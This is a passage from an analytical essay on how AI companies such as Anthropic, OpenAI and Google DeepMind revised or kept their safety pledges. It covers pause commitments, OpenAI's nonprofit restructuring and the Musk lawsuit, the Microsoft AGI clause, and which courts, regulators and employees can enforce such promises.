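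It is hard to tell whether that moment has come. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching its most advanced danger thresholds within two years, including one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. But a reasonable probability may be less than 50%, and such a system might still fall short of AGI as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI could also expect to reach AGI first. The pledge's status is therefore "untested".

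OpenAI has meanwhile given the promise less prominence. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company that April and did not mention standing aside. In the closest passage, he expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which it could do without giving up any business to a rival. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise to stand aside.

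The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the company's agreement with two state attorneys general preserved it, including the promise, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The wording has survived for more than eight years, so a distant trigger doesn't by itself make a company delete a pledge. But OpenAI gives up nothing by keeping this one, because its trigger is so hard to recognise.

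### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge had a clearer trigger. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Anthropic would pause if a model crossed a danger threshold before the company had the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

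Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It hoped to define them once it knew more about the models they would cover. Until then, nobody could say how much Anthropic would have to sacrifice to keep its promise for those levels.

The policy always had an escape clause in a footnote. GovAI compared the versions and found that the clause was first meant for extreme emergencies and later came to cover ordinary competition.

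| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it |
| October 2024 | If another developer had passed, or would soon pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | In most circumstances, because Anthropic now promised to delay its most capable models only in two specific situations |

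Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic said that if it used the clause, it would also seriously try to persuade the US government to regulate. Even so, one careless competitor is much more likely than an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic had turned a nearly unconditional pledge into a conditional one 13 months after making it.

Anthropic also changed some triggers. In 2023, its rules automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. From October 2024, that ability would trigger only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought it dangerous enough at the level first chosen. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, but the change also removed a deadline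 for deciding what the later levels would involve.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the general pause pledge. Besides the argument about collective action described earlier, Anthropic said that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous about whether models had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

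Another reason was the pledge's effect on Anthropic's own judgement. GovAI explains that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Suppose a company promised to stop selling its software once it could pick a wanted person out of a stadium crowd, and in tests the software succeeds seven times in ten. The company would lose a year's sales if its managers called that a pass and nothing if they called it inconclusive, so they may honestly come to see the result as inconclusive.

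By then, Anthropic's models were close enough to its thresholds for this to matter. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold based on the higher of the two. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own, a much smaller burden than a pause. Still, Anthropic rewrote its thresholds just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the nearest one.

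### Whether the pledge was ever meant to bind

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. By his account, the policies were supposed to make companies build safeguards faster, try out practices governments could later require, and create agreement about the risks. A long voluntary pause, he said, was never one of the main goals. He thought a promise to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea, and wished the first policy had not given such a strong impression of containing one.

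Karnofsky objected mostly to how much the safeguards would slow Anthropic down. He saw no plausible way to build the highest safeguards in the time available without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much, because he expected some competitors to see its pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the partners' game described earlier, they would be partners who keep working whatever Anthropic does.

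Some critics remember the promise differently, saying Anthropic employees told them the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. One said he had heard this more than a dozen times when he asked staff what would stop the company from pushing AI forward too fast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally.

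The wording supports the critics, at least for the first 13 months. An ordinary reader would not infer from a footnote about extreme emergencies that Anthropic might carry on because a competitor was careless. The company's case is stronger after October 2024, when the footnote did cover that situation, but employees could still have corrected anyone who took the pledge as unconditional. GovAI concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and had failed to correct it.

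The same analysis was nevertheless partly favourable to the rewrite. It described a first reaction that was mostly negative but became more positive after study of the new reports that Anthropic promised to publish on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. The analysis listed three choices for a company that could not build the required safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and then use the escape clause, or drop the pledge and say why. It favoured the last, partly because a company that wanted to use the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little risk.

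That comparison leaves out the value of waiting. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the pledge until it arose, in case regulation or better security came first. Karnofsky conceded that waiting would not obviously have been a mistake, but he favoured acting sooner because he thought the old policy was already distorting Anthropic's plans by making staff choose between safety work they could finish and work aimed at standards they could not reach. GovAI also acknowledged that the change gave up a credible way for Anthropic to show it considered the danger serious, because publishing a worrying report while still releasing the model would not have the same effect as a pause.

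### What remains of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the general pledge. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, which added no commitment because the company already had that freedom.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two narrower promises to delay development and release. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of leading researchers. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has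 good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

In both situations, pausing would set the company back relatively little. A company with a clear lead can lose some of it and still be ahead, and a company whose competitors are all careful won't fall behind by being careful too. The promises do not cover a close race against careless competitors, where a pause would set the company back the most. Anthropic thought such a race likely enough to prepare for. Even the promises it made may seldom apply, since the company says it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

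The July version also settled a disputed question about when AI counts as dramatically speeding up its own development. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools helped researchers a great deal but other things slowed them down, so that overall progress was no faster than before. It meant the threshold to capture the start of rapid self-improvement. The reading is defensible, but it makes the remaining delay promises harder to trigger, because the threshold is supposed to match Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model.

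Anthropic's chief executive now rejects stopping or pausing AI development as a general policy, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argues for slowing down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince it.

### Pause pledges at the other companies

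OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that these three companies and Anthropic had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger limits. Some cited their competitors' conduct. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and reviewers complained that the changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

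The index's summary does not separate the companies that weakened their pledges from those that voided them, but its recommendations suggest some differences. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing. It asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisory group, and Meta to make its danger thresholds measurable. A company can also keep a pause pledge in its framework and never have to pause, if its executives can overrule safety advice or nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

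GovAI had warned that other companies might lower their commitments after Anthropic's rewrite, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. The index is consistent with that warning, but its evidence runs to June 3, 2026, and some companies may have changed their wording before Anthropic did. Competition would also push all four in the same direction even if none of them copied another.

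All four companies still have a similar promise on paper in the Seoul commitments of 2024, which rule out any model whose risks safeguards cannot keep below the company's thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it can make the pledge easier to keep by rewriting its framework without changing the Seoul text.

In 2026, some of the same companies began to speak in favour of a pause that everyone would join. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause. Like Anthropic's remaining promises, these proposals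 would require a company to stop only when stopping would not put it behind its competitors.

### When the trigger did arrive

One of Anthropic's thresholds came due while the pledge was still in force. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy, mainly in response to models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards had to stop users from getting such help and prevent thieves from stealing the model.

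Anthropic did so before it was certain that a model had crossed the threshold. According to the company, its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had an incentive to call the unclear result inconclusive and carry on, but in this case it did not.

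Keeping this pledge took a lot of work. The safeguards against misuse relied on classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky recalled that the classifiers needed the cooperation of many teams with other priorities, and that they sometimes blocked harmless requests and annoyed customers. He believed that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, but he was unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic judged the burden on its operations reasonable. It never had to pause, because the safeguards were ready in time.

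On May 14, days before activating the standard, Anthropic weakened the half that dealt with theft by amending the footnote on insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders under state control from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted a biological weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of theft.

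Karnofsky said that people had been confused about what the security standard meant, and that the more ambitious reading of it was not reasonably achievable. Both arguments may be right, but neither was specific to that week, so the standard's approaching activation probably prompted the change. The pledge on misuse therefore counts as kept when tested, and the pledge on security counts as revised.

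In 2026, OpenAI's Astra model approached the company's highest cyber threshold, "Critical". Like Anthropic, OpenAI announced this before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. That is some evidence against the fear that companies will always hide such results. But because OpenAI's chief executive can choose to accept the remaining risk, the company had less to lose from the admission than one that had bound itself to stop.

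Companies may also pause when no threshold requires it. Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company called this a proactive step. A voluntary delay of that length is much easier to accept than the open-ended pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy could require.

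### Distance or cost

| Pledge | What keeping it would take once the event was near | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse | Much staff effort and some annoyed customers | Kept when tested |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security against theft | More than was achievable, on the ambitious reading | Revised days before activation |
| Anthropic's pause at higher safety levels | Potentially years of delay | Revised before coming due |
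| OpenAI's promise to stand aside | Much of its business | Untested, and missing from its newer principles |

Anthropic's three pledges come from the same policy, and none had an outside enforcer. The company kept the one it could afford and revised the others. This suggests that cost explains which pledges survived, but distance could also explain it, because the higher safety levels were further off. More capable models need stronger safeguards, so the most distant promises in a safety framework will usually also be the most expensive. With so few cases, the outcomes alone are not enough to separate the effect of cost from that of distance.

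The timing is more useful evidence. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted 29 months and disappeared when the company was struggling to rule out one threshold and expected that it might soon reach others. If distance itself wore pledges down, Anthropic might have dropped the pledge at any point, most likely while nobody was paying attention to it. Anthropic also said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. The widening of the escape clause in October 2024 fits this pattern less well, since those levels were further away then.

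New managers do not explain the change either. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic throughout, and Karnofsky had helped to design the kind of policy he later rewrote. Present bias does not explain it, because the managers made the change before they had to fulfil the pledge. A better explanation, which theory suggests for precise pledges, is that rewriting them early damages a company less than breaking them later.

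Distance probably mattered more when Anthropic made the promise. The company says it expected from the start, in 2023, that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. A company facing a pause the following month could not have relied on that hope. Anthropic could have made the later part of its pledge depend on government help, which would have made the promise weaker but easier to keep.

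## Do courts, regulators and contract partners keep pledges alive?

Precommitment theory predicts that a pledge will last longer if someone has both the power to punish a breach and a reason to do so. OpenAI's pledges have had several possible enforcers, including two state attorneys general, a wealthy donor and Microsoft. DeepMind's founders and Anthropic's trustees have been possible enforcers at their own labs, and new laws have added public authorities. What an enforcer can achieve depends on whether it has the right to act, for whose benefit, what it can make the company do, and how long it has to act.

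### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it promised that its nonprofit would stay in charge. Five years later, it proposed a plan that, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the plan in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025, the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

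The two officials could step in because OpenAI began as a charity. A charity has no shareholders to defend its purpose, and the people it is supposed to help are usually too numerous and scattered to sue, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for defending it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who on paper are all of humanity because OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone.

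She and Bonta also had good timing. OpenAI risked owing its investors billions if it could not change its structure, and a legal dispute with two states could have delayed the change for years. The attorneys general could therefore threaten OpenAI with a large loss without fining it.

They may not deserve all the credit. The account of their influence comes from Jennings's own office, and OpenAI was also fighting a lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk. Two months before the reversal, the judge in that case indicated that she might block the conversion if Musk could prove his claim. Still, OpenAI kept a pledge that it wanted to drop and had a strong financial reason to drop. This is the best evidence among the pledges discussed so far that an enforcer made a difference.

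### What California and Delaware obtained

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a memorandum with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation, and it can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission and, in most cases, to create other shares with the right to vote for directors.

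On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore lets people outside management overrule the chief executive, who would otherwise have the final say.

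OpenAI also agreed to keep publishing its charter, which includes the promise to assist a rival close to AGI. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine these matters at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. The agreement has no end date, and OpenAI cannot leave it without the attorney general's written consent.

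Delaware obtained much the same terms and advance notice of any significant change in governance. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, had to have no seat on the company's board.

These terms make OpenAI's structure slower and more awkward to change, as Kydland and Prescott recommended for government policy. However, their example was a two-year delay, and California gets three weeks' notice. Another weakness is that the nonprofit has control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. The attorney general would presumably hear about that beforehand, but the memorandum gives him no veto. To stop it, he would have to go to court under charity law, which he remains free to do.

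The protection for the charter is also weak. California requires the company to publish it, but changes to the charter are not among those that require 21 days' notice. Delaware's version is stronger because the company must also use the charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Neither state required OpenAI to say how it would recognise a rival close to AGI, so the promise to assist one is as hard to enforce as before.

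California's agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court but sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, but nobody can say in advance what penalty, if any, would follow. California also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. The memorandum's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars in economic benefit, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. An attorney general who is afraid of driving away a large employer may be slower to sue.

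Some critics think the nonprofit never had much real control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is a little unfair, since the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but it took him back five days later, which lends some support to Weissman's point. The attorneys general preserved the directors' power over the company, but they cannot make the directors want to use it.

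### Why Musk's lawsuit came too late

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman in a federal court in California. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the charitable purpose he gave it for. He said he had given it on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied ever promising to stay a nonprofit forever.

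A donor usually has little say over what a charity does later. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting into a business. Musk tried to get around this by claiming he had created a trust. His right to challenge the conversion depended on whether he had. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers strongly suggested that if he had, she would be inclined to block it.

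In March 2025 the judge called that question "a toss-up" and declined to block the conversion before a trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026, in an order available on FindLaw, she refused OpenAI's request to decide the claims without a trial. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because he had donated through an intermediary, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

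During the three-week trial, jurors heard about Altman's firing and about Brockman's old journal, where he had written that going commercial without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". None of this affected the result. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late, and on May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors answered yes. Following the form's instructions, they stopped there and never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who adopted its finding.

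Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so he needed to show that the breach, or his discovery of it, came after August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk dated the breach to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, he claimed, made OpenAI remove its cap on investors' returns. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019.

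A time limit like this makes it harder to enforce a pledge that a company weakens gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have said that the nonprofit was still in control and that investors' profits were capped. By the time the business was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the first steps were too old to challenge. So if a company departs from its pledge in small steps, a court may never rule on the whole departure. California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring claims of this kind, which is one reason he is a better enforcer than a donor.

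OpenAI's lawyer said Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The jury did not rule on his motives, but a rival is an odd party to enforce a charitable pledge. Musk had the money and a reason to sue. He asked the court to send up to $150 billion to charity, remove Altman and undo OpenAI's new structure. Those remedies would have helped xAI whether or not they helped the public. Few donors without a competing business would have paid for such a case.

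Musk said at once that he would appeal. His chances looked poor because the date of the breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

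Musk also faced a possible delay in appealing, because the same lawsuit contains competition claims that the court has not decided, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish before appealing any of it. The day after the verdict, he asked for a separate final judgment on the trust claims. By August 10, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account of the case). In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Headlines about an appeal by xAI refer to a different dispute, over trade secrets (International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

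In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to handle every claim that has no final judgment. The two sides could therefore settle them all before any court decides whether OpenAI owed the public the nonprofit it described in 2015.

### The AGI clause and a partner's own interests

A business partner enforces a contract when it benefits from doing so. Suppose Halden had promised a hospital chain in writing that it would never sell to the police, because some patients avoid hospitals that use police software. Halden's managers value breaking the promise at $1.6 million, and a police sale would cost the hospitals $1 million in lost patients. Halden could then pay the hospitals $1.2 million to release it from the promise. Both would gain, but the people whose faces the police would scan would have no part in the bargain.

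Something similar happened to a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI said it was licensing only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The clause was a rare safety-minded promise in a commercial contract, since it would have kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's hands. Willison (2026) traced its history through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

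| Date | What reaching AGI would have done |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | End Microsoft's commercial rights, with no public test for AGI beyond the charter's definition |
| 2023 | The same, but AGI now reportedly meant systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | End Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods, once an independent panel confirmed OpenAI's claim (the access would end in 2030 in any case) |
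| April 2026 | Apparently nothing |

The 2023 definition moved the trigger to a point where Microsoft no longer had much to lose. The $100 billion was the total that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under their profit caps. Microsoft would therefore have lost its rights only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay it everything it was owed.

Later changes were part of larger trades. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026, Microsoft accepted a non-exclusive licence. In return, it was assured that the licence would last through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase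 to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

The clause restrained Microsoft, which therefore had good reason to want it removed, and only OpenAI could have insisted on keeping it. Microsoft did nothing wrong, and neither company broke the contract. The attorneys general had finished negotiating six months earlier, and the California agreement does not mention the clause. Under the coding rule, the clause counts as "revised", although the companies did not tell readers what they had removed.

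The cap on investors' returns had the same defect. A counterparty will protect a pledge it profits from. If the pledge is meant to benefit the public, the contract needs a party that represents the public.

### DeepMind's conditions of sale

DeepMind's founders tried to provide such protection themselves. When they sold the lab to Google in 2014, they obtained the ban on military and surveillance uses described earlier and Google's agreement to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. They had bargaining power until the sale, but afterwards they worked for the company whose promises they would have to enforce.

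Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board. Neither side published the terms of the sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether a court could have enforced them, or whether anyone but the founders could have asked a court to do so. SoftBank's undertakings about Arm, by contrast, were public and enforceable.

DeepMind's founders later sought a stronger safeguard. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google, which already owned DeepMind, ended the talks. The founders could offer little in exchange except to keep working there.

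Google was in the same position as the government in Kydland and Prescott's patent example. The ethics board had helped Google buy DeepMind, but after the purchase it could only constrain Google. The attorneys general overseeing OpenAI were better placed because they bargained before the restructuring and kept their legal powers afterwards.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust counts as an enforcer because its trustees are outside management and can penalize it, though Anthropic designed the Trust. The trustees are a small group with no financial stake in the company, and they are supposed to act for humanity's long-term benefit. They choose some of Anthropic's directors and can eventually choose a majority. Their main remedy is to replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive, and this remedy has no time limit.

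The Trust cannot stop Anthropic from rewriting its pledges. Anthropic's board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the trustees, who have no veto. That was the arrangement when Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the change, since the argument for it was about what would be best for society, not only for the company.

Two months later, Anthropic expanded the Trust's role. The trustees can now request an outside review of the company's reports on the risks of its models, and the reviewers need their approval. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These changes make the trustees more likely to notice a problem, which raises p, the chance of detection, in the keep-or-break condition but does not change S, the sanction.

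The Trust's independence is also limited, because Anthropic's rules let a large enough majority of its shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That majority is deliberately hard to assemble, but shareholders have the most to gain if the company drops an expensive pledge. OpenAI cannot release itself from the California agreement in this way. Trustees who replaced Anthropic's board to save a safety pledge might also face the same resistance that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

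### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Governments have begun to enforce the safety commitments that companies publish. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and has barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and an accompanying code of practice asks signatories to write a framework and give it to the regulator.

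| Law | Who can enforce it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission, whose power to fine the Act scheduled for August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

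The state penalties are tiny compared with the potential gains. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, and a million dollars is roughly what one well-paid researcher earns. A European fine could hurt, since 3 percent of $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million. But even that might be less than the profit from releasing a leading model a few months early, and a company would discount the fine further if the case took years.

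A small fine can still damage a lab's reputation if the finding behind it is embarrassing, and an official investigation can uncover internal documents that no journalist would see. The laws therefore probably do more to raise the chance of detection (p) and the loss of reputation (R) than to raise S.

The bigger gap is that the American laws enforce only the framework a company has today. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change, but it does not have to show that the new version is as strict as the old one. If Halden had a framework that ruled out police sales, it could not secretly sell to the police, but it could delete the rule, publish its reasons and then sell. Such a law should lead companies to revise pledges rather than break them. Consistent with this, Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than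 eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which the law allowed.

### Shareholders as enforcers

A stock market listing would add another group who can sue. OpenAI has been moving towards a public offering that could be one of the largest ever. Investors who buy shares can sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money when the truth came out. They generally must sue within two years of discovering the deception and within five years of the deception itself.

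Damages for defrauding shareholders can far exceed any fine in the new AI laws. In May 2022, Musk posted that his $44 billion purchase of Twitter was "temporarily on hold" until the company showed that fake accounts had not overrun the site. Twitter's shares fell 9.7 percent that day. A jury later found that he had defrauded shareholders, and a judge upheld the verdict in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) begins, "Buyer's remorse is not an exception to the securities laws." One of the shareholders' lawyers said Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest.

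Musk has appealed, arguing that nothing connected the fall in price to a false statement, as *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026) reports. Shareholders suing an AI company would have to prove such a connection too. Suppose a listed lab says it tested a model as its framework requires, when it had skipped half the tests. Investors would have a case only if they could show that the statement was false when the lab made it, that it mattered to the share price, and that the price fell because the truth emerged.

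Securities law discourages companies from lying about a pledge but hardly discourages them from dropping one. If a lab announced that it would never pause, it would deceive nobody, and its shares might well go up. The European Commission's fine over WhatsApp was likewise for giving misleading information, not for dropping a pledge. Shareholders also sue to recover their own money, and in some cases they would have reason to complain that the company had kept an expensive pledge it had never warned them about.

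### Do companies promise less when someone can enforce it?

A company that expects to pay for breaking its word can protect itself by promising less, as Strotz's planner might.

The two leading labs seem to have reacted to SB 53 in roughly this way. OpenAI keeps its legal duties and its more ambitious practices in separate documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a court agrees that only the compliance document has legal force, nobody will be able to enforce the companies' most ambitious promises. It is also doubtful that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge out of fear of SB 53, because it had already put its legal duties in the compliance framework.

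OpenAI's agreement with California is cautious in the same way, but less so. It specifies exactly who appoints directors and how many days' notice the attorney general gets, but its terms on conduct are much looser, such as the promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens". It lets a committee halt a dangerous release but doesn't specify when the committee must do so. Similarly, more climate targets disappeared in countries that required environmental reporting.

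Other companies, though, have made exact, enforceable promises, including SoftBank when it bought Arm and Google when it bought Fitbit. OpenAI gave the attorneys general more than it had meant to. Each company wanted to complete a deal, and binding promises helped it win political support or official approval. A lab that writes a safety framework gets no comparable approval in return, so a law that makes the framework enforceable only makes ambitious promises riskier to include.

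Legislators could avoid this by setting the minimum themselves. SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must cover, including how the company identifies catastrophic risks and protects its model weights, but it lets each company choose its own danger thresholds. Thresholds fixed by law would be harder to evade but also easier to get wrong. Anthropic has already had to correct its own threshold for models that can copy themselves, and a legislature would take much longer to make such a correction.

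## Can employees, governments and the public hold a lab to its word?

Most people who care about a lab's pledges cannot enforce them in court. Employees can resign or talk to reporters, customers can leave, and politicians can publicly embarrass the company. In the keep-or-break condition, such pressure mostly raises R, the reputation a company expects to lose, including its appeal to staff and buyers. But people can also press a company to drop a pledge, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026.

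### What people without legal power can threaten

Suppose ten of Halden's engineers threaten to leave if it fills the police order, and replacing each of them would cost $250,000. Filling the order is worth $1.6 million more to Halden's managers than refusing it. They would refuse it if they expected all ten engineers to leave, at a cost of $2.5 million, but fill it if they expected only five to leave, at a cost of $1.25 million.

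Employees' threat to resign is unusually strong at AI labs, because few people can do the most advanced research and a competitor will quickly hire anyone who leaves. Equity weakens this threat, because labs pay staff partly in shares that they earn gradually over several years, and employees who resign lose the shares they haven't yet earned. Employees with shares also gain when the company's value rises, even if it rises because managers have dropped an expensive pledge.

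Leaks matter because outsiders can't see most breaches. People who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told a reporter that it had never received its promised computing power, which is how the public found out. Confidentiality agreements make such leaks risky, and anonymous sources can rarely publish the documents that would settle whether a pledge was broken.

Customers and politicians are less dependable. Most customers choose a model for its price and quality, and few follow a lab's policies closely enough to notice a change. The public also forgets, and news outlets often don't report a broken promise, as happened with most of the failed climate targets. Politicians can revive an issue but often can do little more. The UK parliamentarians who complained about Google's late Gemini report got a public reply but had no power to penalize the company.

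### Google's weapons ban

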